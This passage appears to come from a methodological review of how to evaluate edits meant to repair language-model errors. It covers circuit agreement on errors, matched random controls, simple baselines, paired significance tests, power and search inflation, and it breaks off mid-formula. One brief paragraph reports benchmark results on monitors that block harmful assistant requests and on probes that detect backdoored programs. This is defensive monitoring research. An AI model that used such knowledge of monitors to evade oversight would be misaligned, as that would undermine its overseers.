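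Researchers usually report one average score for this test. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately on prompts that GPT-2 got right and prompts it got wrong. A circuit matched an error only if it predicted the same wrong name as GPT-2. They tested the manual circuit and three circuits that automatic methods had found. The automatic circuits consist of connections between components.

| Circuit | Right answers matched, mean ablation (%) | Errors matched, mean ablation (%) | Right answers matched, resample ablation (%) | Errors matched, resample ablation (%) |
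|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge Pruning, about 264 connections | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

The first column of figures adds the published gaps to the error figures (own calculation). Errors are so rare on this task that, under mean ablation, the manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts (own calculation) even though it misses most of the errors.

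Because there are only two names to choose from, the manual circuit gives the right answer whenever it fails to reproduce an error. Ablating everything outside the circuit would therefore fix about 750 of the 884 errors on the 100,000 prompts, but it would also break about 500 correct answers (own calculation). Most of the errors must depend on something outside the circuit. Anyone who assumed that the circuit's 26 heads perform the whole task, and searched only among them for a fault, would miss it.

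Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors were simply close calls, which any disturbance would flip, by pairing each error with a right answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The manual circuit still matched 94.9% of those right answers and only 14.8% of the errors. The automatic methods were designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, rather than to favor correct answers. When the researchers gave errors half the weight in one ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

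Circuits do not always match a model's errors less often than its right answers. On a task of completing the documentation for a Python function, one circuit matched 69.4% of a small model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. On hard science questions, a circuit from Llama-3.1-8B matched 54.9% of errors and 80.0% of right answers. But it matched only 46.7% of the right answers that were equally close calls, so its apparent weakness on errors was a weakness on close calls in general. Neither result predicts how another circuit will perform, so a researcher has to measure error agreement for the specific circuit being studied.

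### Where the missing errors came from

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads that would reproduce the errors when added to the manual circuit. They considered all 144 heads at 25 kinds of word position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. The search rewarded additions that reproduced more errors, and penalised the circuit if agreement on right answers fell by more than half a percentage point. It selected 63 additions.

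On 26,000 held-out prompts, the extended circuit matched 75.1% of GPT-2's 225 errors, up from 14.2%, which is 137 more errors. Its agreement with GPT-2 on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 answers. On another 5,200 prompts, that agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the search was supposed to allow.

Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. A little improvement is expected, because every restored head brings the circuit closer to the full model, which reproduces all its own errors by definition. The chosen extension reproduced far more of the errors, but it was found by a search and the random ones were not.

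The study's most useful evidence comes from tracing particular errors through the model. In many of them, information about the object being given (the bone) reaches the heads that are supposed to steer the answer away from the repeated name. It changes their signal, and the Name Movers then copy the wrong name. When the researchers inserted only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Replacing the information about the object with what the added heads would have read from the word "snack" restored the right name on 107 of the 137. When the researchers held the steering heads' output fixed during this replacement, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the effect depends on those heads.

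A second route begins in the first layer, where five heads change how the model represents the correct name. This makes the name harder for later heads to retrieve. Inserting that change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These traces explain why components found by studying successes may be the wrong ones to edit. The Name Movers write the wrong name, but they process their input the same way they do when the model is right. Ablating them would damage the copying that the model needs for its right answers. The heads that let the object interfere would be a better target. However, Zhang and colleagues made the "snack" replacement inside the extended circuit, and an edit to the full model could fix fewer errors or break other answers.

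A head's visible role can also be a misleading guide to its importance. In their review of attention-head experiments, Kadem and Zheng conclude that heads with readable linguistic patterns are often dispensable, while critical heads may compute something nobody can read. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between the heads that most clearly show a role and those that most improve performance when edited.

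### How a plain bias can imitate a mechanism

Every error in the naming task is a preference for the repeated name. This allows a crude rival explanation, that the omitted heads only push the model towards that name.

The same rival exists for any repair on questions with two possible answers, A and B. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's score for A minus its score for B on question *x*. Adding a constant δ to every score for A changes the answer on exactly those questions where

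−δ < *m*(*x*) < 0.

An edit that shifts a model from answer B towards answer A changes its answer on questions where B was narrowly ahead. The change fixes an error if A is right and introduces one if B is right, so accuracy rises whenever A is right on more than half of these questions. A model that leans too far towards B will therefore improve under any edit that favours A, whatever else the edit does.

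Zhang and colleagues tested whether a general lean towards the repeated name could explain the errors. They added a constant to that name's score in the original circuit, chosen so that agreement on right answers matched the extended circuit's. This shift reproduced 20.4% of the errors, while restoring the heads reproduced 75.1%. A general lean therefore can't explain which prompts the model gets wrong, so the heads must carry information about individual prompts.

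Another of their attempts failed the same test. They filled in the ablated components with activations from prompts the model had got wrong, and the circuits reproduced more errors. But a simple shift in the scores reproduced at least as many errors, with about the same loss of right answers, so the result doesn't show that those activations contained the cause. On multiple-choice science questions, a fixed adjustment for each answer letter raised a Qwen circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and its agreement on right answers from 59.3% to 70.3%, though these figures come from only 169 questions.

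Steering directions can also contain this kind of bias. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour may be taboo, normal or expected depending on the setting. They built steering directions from multiple-choice questions where A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping each direction fixed. A direction that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning.

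When the answers were given different letters, steering still mostly pushed the model towards the old letters. With the original lettering, steering moved the margin between the two answers' log-probabilities by 4.63 in the intended direction. Across the five other letterings, it moved the margin by an average of 3.39 towards the old letter and 0.29 towards the intended meaning (own calculation). The part of each direction that most directly affects the letters' scores made up 15.4% of its squared length and produced 96.3% of the effect on the old letters.

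Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random directions of equal length from these figures. The learned directions easily beat the random ones but still didn't do what their construction suggested. A random control tests whether a direction matters, not what it represents. On a different dataset of social judgements, the directions did follow the meaning, so steering isn't always biased this way, but the possibility should be checked each time.

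### What a fair control has to match

The usual control is to make the same edit to randomly chosen components. The result depends heavily on how the researcher chooses them. At least four things should be the same for both edits.

1. **The number of components.** Ablating 20 heads disturbs a model more than ablating two.
2. **The layer.** In the fact-editing experiments of Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer alone explained almost all the variation in success. If the chosen heads are all in late layers and the random ones are spread through the model, a difference between them may reflect only depth.
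3. **The size of the disturbance.** Some heads write much larger vectors into the residual stream than others, so removing them changes more.
4. **The search effort.** If the researcher tried 800 edits and kept the best, the control should also be the best of 800, chosen on the same discovery set but without the analysis.

A control that fails on any of these will usually be too easy to beat. For example, Monitor's control used 500 random neurons, the same number as the verse neurons, but these were too few to have much effect on the model.

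Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, tested the chosen components more carefully than most. One task in the benchmark gives Qwen2.5-7B pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats "B", at which point the model should prefer "blue" to the other two colours. Erramilli ranked all 784 attention heads by how strongly they attended to the right colour, ablated the top 32 one at a time, and kept eight. Erramilli then matched each of the eight with a control head that had an output of similar size and came from the same layer and the same group of heads (those that share keys and values, the quantities attention uses to look things up). On 256 new prompts, ablating the chosen heads cut the right colour's lead by 3.454, compared with 0.170 for the controls.

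That 20-fold difference can't come from the number of heads or their layers, and it is unlikely to come from the size of their outputs. Some of it may come from how the heads were selected, because Erramilli kept the eight heads partly for their measured effects and chose the controls without looking at theirs. More importantly for repairs, the test used only prompts that the model already solved, with the right colour at least four times as likely as the average of the other two. It shows that the heads support right answers, but according to the naming study, we shouldn't infer from this that any of them causes wrong answers.

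Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used a looser control. They showed two vision-language models pictures that defy common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete "The wolf is howling at the". They found the 20 attention heads that most favoured the common-sense word ("moon") and the 20 that most favoured what the picture showed ("sun"). When they strengthened the first group's attention to text and weakened the second group's attention to the image, the share of common-sense answers in LLaVA-NeXT rose from 27% to 74%. As a control, they scaled the attention of 100 random heads in the same way, which had little effect.

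The control heads outnumbered the edited ones, which makes the comparison stricter in that respect. But Ortu and colleagues drew the control heads at random from the whole model, while the edited heads were concentrated in the last layers. The picture-favouring heads also gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head, so multiplying image attention by the same factor changes an average head only about a third as much (own calculation).

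Other checks in the study are stronger. When the 20 picture-favouring heads were blocked from attending to the image, accuracy on ordinary questions about objects in photographs stayed at 84% for one model and 87% for the other. However, this edit was milder than the strongest one in the main experiment. Ortu and colleagues also repeated the search on a second set of pictures and found 13 of the same 20 picture-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in the other model. Two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average (own calculation).

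None of this repairs an error, because the wolf in the picture really is howling at the sun. The study's "factual accuracy" is the share of cases where the model scores the common-sense word, here "moon", above the word that matches the picture. The model may still not say "moon" after the edit. At the strongest setting, the common-sense word's average rank among all possible next words in LLaVA-NeXT fell from 3rd to 31st.

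*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* tests how zeroing attention heads affects code completion, including completions the model gets wrong. The researchers ranked the heads by SHAP values, which measure how much each head contributed to a classifier's predictions of whether a completion would be right. They zeroed heads from both ends and the middle of the ranking, as well as equal numbers of random heads, though the random heads are not the most informative control. They ran each test on 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect completions.

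Zeroing a few of the heads associated with wrong completions raised accuracy, but so did zeroing a few of those associated with right completions. If the ranking separated heads that cause errors from those that prevent them, the second edit should have lowered accuracy. Removing heads at random or from the middle of the ranking led to a gradual decline, whereas removing too many from either end made performance collapse. In the smallest model, when predicting line endings, the collapse came after removing 400 heads associated with right completions or 200 associated with wrong ones, out of 720. The heads at both ends of the ranking evidently matter a great deal to the task, but the ranking doesn't show which of them produce the mistakes. The researchers suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits, but they haven't tested this.

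| Study | Same number as the edit? | Same layers? | Similar disturbance? | Same search effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erramilli | Yes | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Ortu and colleagues | No, more | No | No | No |
| *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* | Yes | No | No | Partly |

The last entry is "partly" because the researchers tried the same range of sizes for the random heads.

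Using one random edit as a control is rarely enough. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single random steering direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The intended directions still had much larger effects, 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. But if a repair beat that control by only three points, an unlucky draw could explain the whole difference. Likewise, in the triage study, changing random concepts fixed more missed hazards than changing the relevant ones.

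Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared learned directions with three controls. The first was a random direction of the same length, which matches the size of the push. The second was built from the same examples with the labels shuffled, which matches the procedure as well. The third was matched by how much it changed the model's output on unrelated text, which is a better measure of disturbance than length. The learned directions clearly outperformed all three controls across four models and seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, and Raj had fixed the layer and strength before the final test. Those behaviours aren't errors with right answers, but researchers could use the same controls to test repairs.

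### Whether a simpler change would do as well

The simplest baseline is the unedited model, which researchers sometimes forget to include. In another *ObserverBench* task, methods had to choose a set of GPT-2 heads whose removal would reduce the right name's lead by a target amount. Erramilli scored each choice by its average distance from that target over all prompts, so lower scores are better. A method that predicted this distance directly scored 0.833, much better than the 1.076 of a method that predicted each set's average effect. Making no edit would have scored 0.750, better than both. In a follow-up with new prompts and a larger target, the method that predicted distance scored 0.891, better than the 1.000 for making no edit.

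The method based on average effects did badly because averages hide variation between prompts. If one set of heads reduces the lead by one on every prompt, and another reduces it by zero on half the prompts and by two on the rest, their average effects are identical. This matters for repairs because attribution scores are often averages too, so a head that lowers the right answer's score on average may have nothing to do with a given error.

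Output scores are another baseline that takes little compute, as Roy and colleagues found on trivia questions. *ObserverBench* includes a test in which a monitor decides which of an assistant's requests to block, with larger penalties for more harmful ones. A probe combined with the severity of each request had an average loss of 2.155. The model's own output scores, combined with severity in the same way, had an average loss of 1.744, almost equal to the best possible 1.740. On a test of finding backdoors in submitted programs, though, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.868 for a classifier that used the text and 0.830 for one that used the model's output scores.

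Prompting has been a hard baseline for steering to beat. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for making a model write about a chosen concept, found that simple methods outperformed SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE features steer much better on the same benchmark if researchers label them using labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions, though they were still not fully competitive with prompting. Part of the earlier deficit therefore came from choosing the wrong features, so a failed edit may be weak evidence against SAEs themselves. Prompting might have less of an advantage on repairs, because telling a model to mention a concept is more likely to work than telling it to stop making a mistake.

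The prompt used for comparison has to be a serious attempt to fix the errors. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) compares its method with seven others, including LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. But its prompting baseline is the standard "You are a helpful assistant," which measures the unedited model rather than what a well-written prompt could achieve.

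Light fine-tuning sometimes does clearly worse than an edit. In Yang and colleagues' planted-logo experiments, fine-tuning removed far less of the attack than their edit did with the same clean images. This is good evidence that the edit is useful, although editing the final layer by default also beat fine-tuning.

Nguyen and colleagues raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 2.1 to 2.5 points by removing up to three heads. The most informative comparison would take very little work. A researcher could keep the heads, fit a single bonus for "yes" or "no" on the discovery set, and apply it to the held-out test set. If the bonus fixed largely the same questions as removing the heads did, the heads were probably affecting the model's tendency to answer "yes", and there would be no need to suppose that they interfered with how it processed the input. If the bonus fixed few of those questions,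 there would be a much stronger case that the heads have a more specific effect.

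## Whether a small gain is larger than chance

Removing up to three attention heads raised SmolLM3's accuracy on the 500 MBPP test problems from 50.4% to 52.0%, or from 252 correct programs to 260. Whether eight extra programs are more than luck depends on how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong, which Nguyen and colleagues don't report.

### Comparing the two models question by question

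One way to judge the gain is to calculate a standard error for each accuracy and combine the two as if the models had been tested on different problems. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. With 500 problems and about 50% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference between the scores then has a standard error of 3.2 points, which is twice the gain.

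This overstates the uncertainty, because both models took the same test. If the 500 problems happen to be easy, both scores go up and the difference hardly changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends analyzing the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The more closely the models' results match across questions, the more this reduces the uncertainty, and an edited model usually gets the same result as its original on nearly every question.

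To find the standard error, give each question a score of +1 if the edit fixed it, −1 if the edit broke it and 0 if nothing changed. Let *F* be the number of fixed errors, *B* the number of broken answers and *n* the number of questions. The average score is the net gain, (*F* − *B*)/*n*, and the average squared score is (*F* + *B*)/*n*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing it by *n* and taking the square root gives

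standard error = √[(*F* + *B*) − (*F* − *B*)²/*n*] / *n*.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the changed answers. If the edit has no overall effect on accuracy, each changed answer is as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the chance that *F* + *B* fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real changes did. When *F* is larger than *B*, the exact two-sided version is

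*p* = 2 × [C(*F* + *B*, *F*) + C(*F* + *B*, *F* + 1) + … + C(*F* + *B*, *F* + *B*)] / 2^(*F* + *B*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 questions, eight fixes and one break. The 11 unchanged answers play no part, and *p* is 0.039 (own calculation). So even a gain of 35 points only just passes the usual 5% threshold when it comes from nine changed answers.

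The table applies both formulas to two ways SmolLM3 could have gained eight programs, and to three edits from earlier sections. The standard errors and p-values are this report's own calculations, except for Liu's p-value.

| Edit | Questions | Fixed | Broken | Net gain (points) | Standard error (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 on MBPP, first possibility | 500 | 20 | 12 | +1.6 | 1.1 | 0.215 |
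| SmolLM3 on MBPP, second possibility | 500 | 10 | 2 | +1.6 | 0.7 | 0.039 |
| Nwadike and colleagues, steered heads | 256 | 5 | 4 | +0.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Tahimic and Cheng, steered SAE feature | 388 | 11 | 17 | −1.5 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| Liu, trained network | 1,273 | 140 | 104 | +2.8 | 1.2 | 0.025 |

The same gain of 1.6 points could easily be luck in the first row but probably isn't in the second. It is significant at the 5% level only if the edit broke no more than two programs (own calculation), so the accuracies alone aren't enough to tell whether the gain is larger than chance.

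Sometimes the accuracies before and after an edit are enough to show that a gain is larger than chance. On arithmetic, SmolLM3 made 296 errors before the edit and had a net gain of 131 correct answers after it. The uncertainty would be greatest if the edit had fixed all 296 errors and broken 165 correct answers, but even then the gain would be about six standard errors. Under the same worst-case assumption, seven of the 12 gains that Nguyen and colleagues report pass the 5% threshold, though none of the three on MBPP does (own calculation).

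A low p-value rules out only chance as an explanation for a gain. The best edit in the medical triage study fixed 19 errors and introduced four (*p* = 0.003, own calculation), but it may only have made the model more likely to answer "hazard".

A large number of changed answers does not mean that accuracy has changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a one-sided McNemar test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model had damaged it. Two ways of storing Llama-3.1-8B's numbers less precisely changed 8.7% and 9.0% of its results on about 25,000 questions. The first did not change accuracy, while the second lowered it by 0.8 points (*p* = 0.00002). A one-sided p-value is about half the two-sided one, so researchers should use it only if they chose the direction before seeing the result.

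*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that runs these tests, so researchers no longer have to program them. The library takes a table of scores for each question and returns the difference between two models, a confidence interval and a p-value. As a demonstration, Chandrahas ranked nine well-known models by their published accuracies on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after a correction for comparing all 36 pairs.

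Chandrahas had to treat the models' scores as if they came from different sets of questions, because the answers to individual questions weren't public. The smallest of the three gaps, 0.8 points, has a *p* of about 0.03 before the correction (own calculation), so a paired test might well have confirmed it. The library's default sample-size formula also compares two separate proportions, so it greatly overestimates how many questions are needed to test an edit that changes few answers.

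### How many questions a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gain that is really there. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which for one answer per question from each model comes to

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V* / δ².

Here δ is the gain to detect and *V* is the variance of the scores on individual questions. When the gain is small, *V* is almost equal to the share of answers that change. A 5% threshold makes *z*₁ 1.96, and 80% power makes *z*₂ 0.84. If 6% of answers change, detecting a gain of one percentage point takes 2.80² × 0.06 / 0.01², or about 4,700 questions. The next table gives the number for other cases (own calculations).

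| Share of answers that change | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,400 | 2,350 | 580 |
| 6% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 1,170 |
| 12% | 37,700 | 9,400 | 2,350 |
| 20% | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,920 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it, and for the same gain, an edit that changes many answers needs a larger test than one that changes few. Suppose the edit to SmolLM3 fixes 4% of all programs and breaks 2.4%, the rates given by 20 fixes and 12 breaks in 500 problems. A test with 500 problems would have only about a 29% chance of showing a significant gain, and an 80% chance would take about 1,950 problems (own calculation).

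Kübler and colleagues show that a test loses no power when it drops questions whose results would never change. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions, with some randomness in its answers. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which two compressed versions of the model differed from the original. This shortcut works better for finding damage than for testing repairs, because it drops the questions a model always gets wrong, which are often the ones an edit is meant to fix.

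### When questions are related

The formulas above assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. But many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages, and an edit that changes how a model reads a passage may change all its answers about that passage. Suppose the ten fixed answers in the second row of the first table came from two passages, five from each, and the two broken ones came from a third. Counted by passage, two improved and one got worse, which is no evidence of a gain.

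Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related questions. Let *d*ᵢ be the score of +1, 0 or −1 for question *i*, and *d̄* the net gain. Subtract *d̄* from each score, add up the results within each cluster, square each cluster's total, and add the squares:

clustered standard error = √[Σ over clusters (Σ within cluster (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*))²] / *n*.

When the answers in a cluster change together, the totals are large and so is the error. Miller calculated the clustered error for the scores of single models. On DROP, which has about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, it was 3.05 times the ordinary error, so the questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones (own calculation). The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. It could be quite different for the change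 in score between a model and its edited version, so a researcher has to calculate it from the edit's own results.

A rougher check is to count clusters instead of questions. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applies McNemar's test to 500 pairs of runs, five for each of 100 programming tasks. The test treats pairs from the same task as independent, so the study also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) puts each question to a model in six wordings and estimates the error by resampling whole questions, which keeps the six wordings together.

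### Noise from the questions and noise from the model

A language model that samples its words at random may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from having tested on one set of questions instead of another. The two add up. If *A* and *B* are the scores of two models on a question, then

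total variance of *A* − *B* = variance across questions of the expected *A* − *B* + average variance of *A* − *B* across reruns of the same question.

The first term on the right is the data noise and the second is the prediction noise. The spread of results across repeated runs of the whole test measures only the prediction noise. Wang criticises studies that report this spread as their full uncertainty, because it does not show whether the gain would carry over to new questions.

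Prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, and averaging over reruns reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if a researcher compares only their totals. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

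Two models trained from the same starting point more closely resemble an edited model and its original. Wang compared such a pair on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, and found that the error from data noise was about a sixth of the error from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total error to about a quarter. If edits behave the same way, a researcher with a fixed set of questions can detect much smaller gains by running both models on them many times. The analysis has to use one average per question, because repeated answers to a question don't increase the number of questions sampled.

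Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce prediction noise. At zero, the model always takes its most probable word, so a question it would otherwise get right 51% of the time counts as always right, and one at 49% as always wrong. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, this triples the variance between questions. An edit can also flip an answer by changing its probability very slightly. When the answer is a single word or letter, Miller recommends scoring the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

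Results aren't fully repeatable at temperature zero either, because small rounding errors can change which word the model picks. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice at that setting, 1.3% of the results switched between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, 2.4% to 2.8% switched. On 500 problems, between 7 and 14 results would switch without any edit (own calculation). At a temperature of 0.3, about 20% of results on the multiple-choice questions changed from one run to the next.

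### Errors that correct themselves

Prediction noise does the most harm when researchers collect a model's errors and test the edit only on those. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 100 questions right on any run, it will get about 30 wrong on the first run. If a researcher then applies an edit that does nothing and reruns only those 30, the model will get about 21 right, for a fix rate of 70%. About 21 of the 70 answers that were right the first time would now be wrong, but the researcher would miss these new errors without rerunning those questions too.

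This is regression to the mean. Some of the questions are in the collection because the model was unlucky, and it may get them right on the next run. If *u* is the chance of a right answer on a question, rerunning the unedited model corrects a share of the errors equal to the average of *u*(1 − *u*) divided by the average of 1 − *u*. This share depends on how *u* varies between questions. Wang found that the Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is the model's accuracy, fits many benchmarks well. It places most questions near "always right" or "always wrong", and under it the share is *p*/2 (own calculation). A model with 80% accuracy would correct about 40% of its errors when rerun without edits, and lose 10% of its correct answers.

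Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They looked for SAE features that push a model towards a particular strategy, such as going back over earlier steps or checking a result by another method. They collected eight answers from each model to every problem in a benchmark and kept only the wrong ones. To try to correct each one, they added "wait" to the end of the model's reasoning so that it would continue, and steered the continuation along one feature picked by a small trained network. With R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, steering corrected 33% of 495 errors on MATH500.

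In a control run, adding "wait" and letting the model continue without steering corrected 21% of the same errors. Nearly two thirds of the apparent repairs therefore needed no steering, and the fair estimate of steering's effect is 12 points, not 33.

They don't report what happens when the model simply restarts the problem. The last column of the next table gives an estimate of this, calculated as half of each model's accuracy on the benchmark, following the rule above (own calculation). AIME25, the 2025 edition of a US mathematics competition, has 30 problems.

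| Model and benchmark | Errors | Corrected after "wait" alone (%) | Corrected with steering (%) | Estimate for a fresh attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 495 | 21 | 33 | 44 |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME25 | 163 | 1 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 141 | 18 | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME25 | 73 | 7 | 14 | 35 |

The estimates are rough, and probably too high for any benchmark that contains problems the model can never solve. But they are well above the steering results in all four rows, so starting again may well correct more errors than steering does. Fang and colleagues tried the harder task of rescuing reasoning that had already gone wrong, and continuing without steering is the right comparison for that. Someone who only wants more correct answers would also need to compare steering with starting again.

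Fang and colleagues describe their result as a 7% absolute improvement in accuracy. That figure is the average difference between steering and "wait" alone as a share of the errors, and it would be much smaller as a share of all answers. On MATH500, R1-Llama-8B got about 12% of its answers wrong, so correcting another 12% of those would raise its accuracy by 1.5 points (own calculation) if steering made no correct answers wrong. Fang and colleagues never applied steering to correct answers, so they could not test that assumption.

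The reported confidence intervals may also be too narrow. The interval of 33% plus or minus 4 points matches what one would get by treating the 495 errors as independent. Up to eight of those errors can come from the same problem, so they may represent as few as 62 problems. If the answers to each problem always succeeded or failed together, the interval would be almost three times as wide (own calculation).

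A sounder design uses three runs. The first, without the edit, identifies the errors. The second repeats this run to measure how many of those errors disappear anyway, and the third measures how many disappear with the edit. The evaluator then compares the second and third runs, which use the same temperature and prompt. Running both the original and edited models on every question is better still, because it also reveals correct answers that the edit turns wrong. Kaplan routinely runs a similar check, which he calls a null test, comparing two independent samples from the same model and expecting a difference of zero. If the null test often gives a difference as large as the one measured for an edit, that difference is not evidence that the edit worked.

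### What 30 problems can show

AIME is popular for testing reasoning, but it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with one SAE feature, its accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%, or from eight correct answers to six. If those two were the only changes, *p* is 0.5. With another feature, accuracy fell to 10.0%, or three correct answers. Even for this larger drop, the lowest possible p-value is 0.06 (own calculations).

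If five answers change and all change in the same direction, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, the same as for five coins all landing the same way. A net change of fewer than six answers therefore can't pass the 5% threshold on a test of any size, and on 30 problems six answers are 20 percentage points. The same two features also lowered the model's scores on difficult science questions by 18 and 24 points. Those scores fit a test of 198 questions, where losses that large can't plausibly be chance, however many answers changed in each direction (own calculation). The harm was therefore probably real, but the evidence for it comes from the larger test.

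Fang and colleagues report an even smaller difference. When they steered R1-Llama-8B away from checking its work by other methods, its accuracy on the 2024 competition fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, or from 14 correct answers to 13. They suggest that constant suppression may remove some useful steps, but a difference of one answer could also be due to chance.

### Showing that an edit did no harm

Researchers often want to show that an edit left the model's other abilities alone, but a p-value above 0.05 is poor evidence for that, because even serious harm would not be significant on a small enough test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends choosing a margin before the experiment, defined as the largest difference one would still call "the same". If the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies between the negative and positive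 margins, the result supports equivalence. Showing just that the edit did no harm, which statisticians call non-inferiority, requires only that the interval stay above the negative margin.

A hypothetical edit fixes 12 answers and breaks 15 on a general test of 1,000 questions. McNemar's test shows no sign of harm (*p* = 0.70). The net change in accuracy is −0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.5 and a 95% interval from −1.3 to +0.7. The researcher can claim that the edit lowers accuracy by less than two points, but not by less than one.

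Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works out how many questions such claims need. He uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, which amounts to checking that a 90% interval lies inside the margin. If *q* is the share of answers that change and *m* is the margin, his formula is

*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √*q* / *m*]².

With 6% of answers changing and a margin of one point, this gives about 3,700 questions. If the edit has no effect on accuracy, that many questions give 80% power for a one-sided claim of no harm, but only about 60% for a claim of equivalence, which has to pass both one-sided tests. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores 80% power for equivalence and raises the requirement to about 5,100 questions (own calculations). Both required numbers of questions go up if the edit slightly lowers accuracy.

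Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a margin in advance. In 1,707 comparisons from public records, the share of answers that switched between right and wrong was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some answers still switched in 128 of these. Equivalent accuracy is therefore only limited assurance, because an edit could break an important answer while fixing an unimportant one.

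A wider margin makes a claim of equivalence weaker. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of ten points to show that the two versions are equally hard. McNemar's test found significant differences for four models, but none was above 4.8 points, so they all counted as equivalent. A ten-point margin is reasonable for matching broad levels of difficulty, but for an edit that gains two points on its target task, it would allow a loss elsewhere five times as large as the gain.

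Even an edit that breaks nothing in a test needs this kind of bound. Agarwal and colleagues found no changes among 72 correct plus signs, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only break rates above about 4%. If 90% of the signs had been correct before the edit, a 4% break rate would add more errors than fixing a third of the original ones would remove (own calculations).

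## Whether the edit was chosen on the questions that score it

A published edit is often the best of hundreds that the researchers tried. Each candidate's score reflects partly its true effect and partly luck with the questions, so the candidate with the highest score tends to be a lucky one. Researchers who report that score overstate the gain. McNemar's test doesn't correct for this, because it is valid only if they picked the edit before seeing any of the answers.

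### How much a search inflates the best score

Take a model with 672 attention heads, and suppose, as an invented case, that removing any one of them has no true effect on accuracy. A researcher removes each head in turn and measures the gain with a standard error of 1 point. If the 672 measured gains are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the best of them is below *x* points is

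P(best < *x*) = Φ(*x*)^672,

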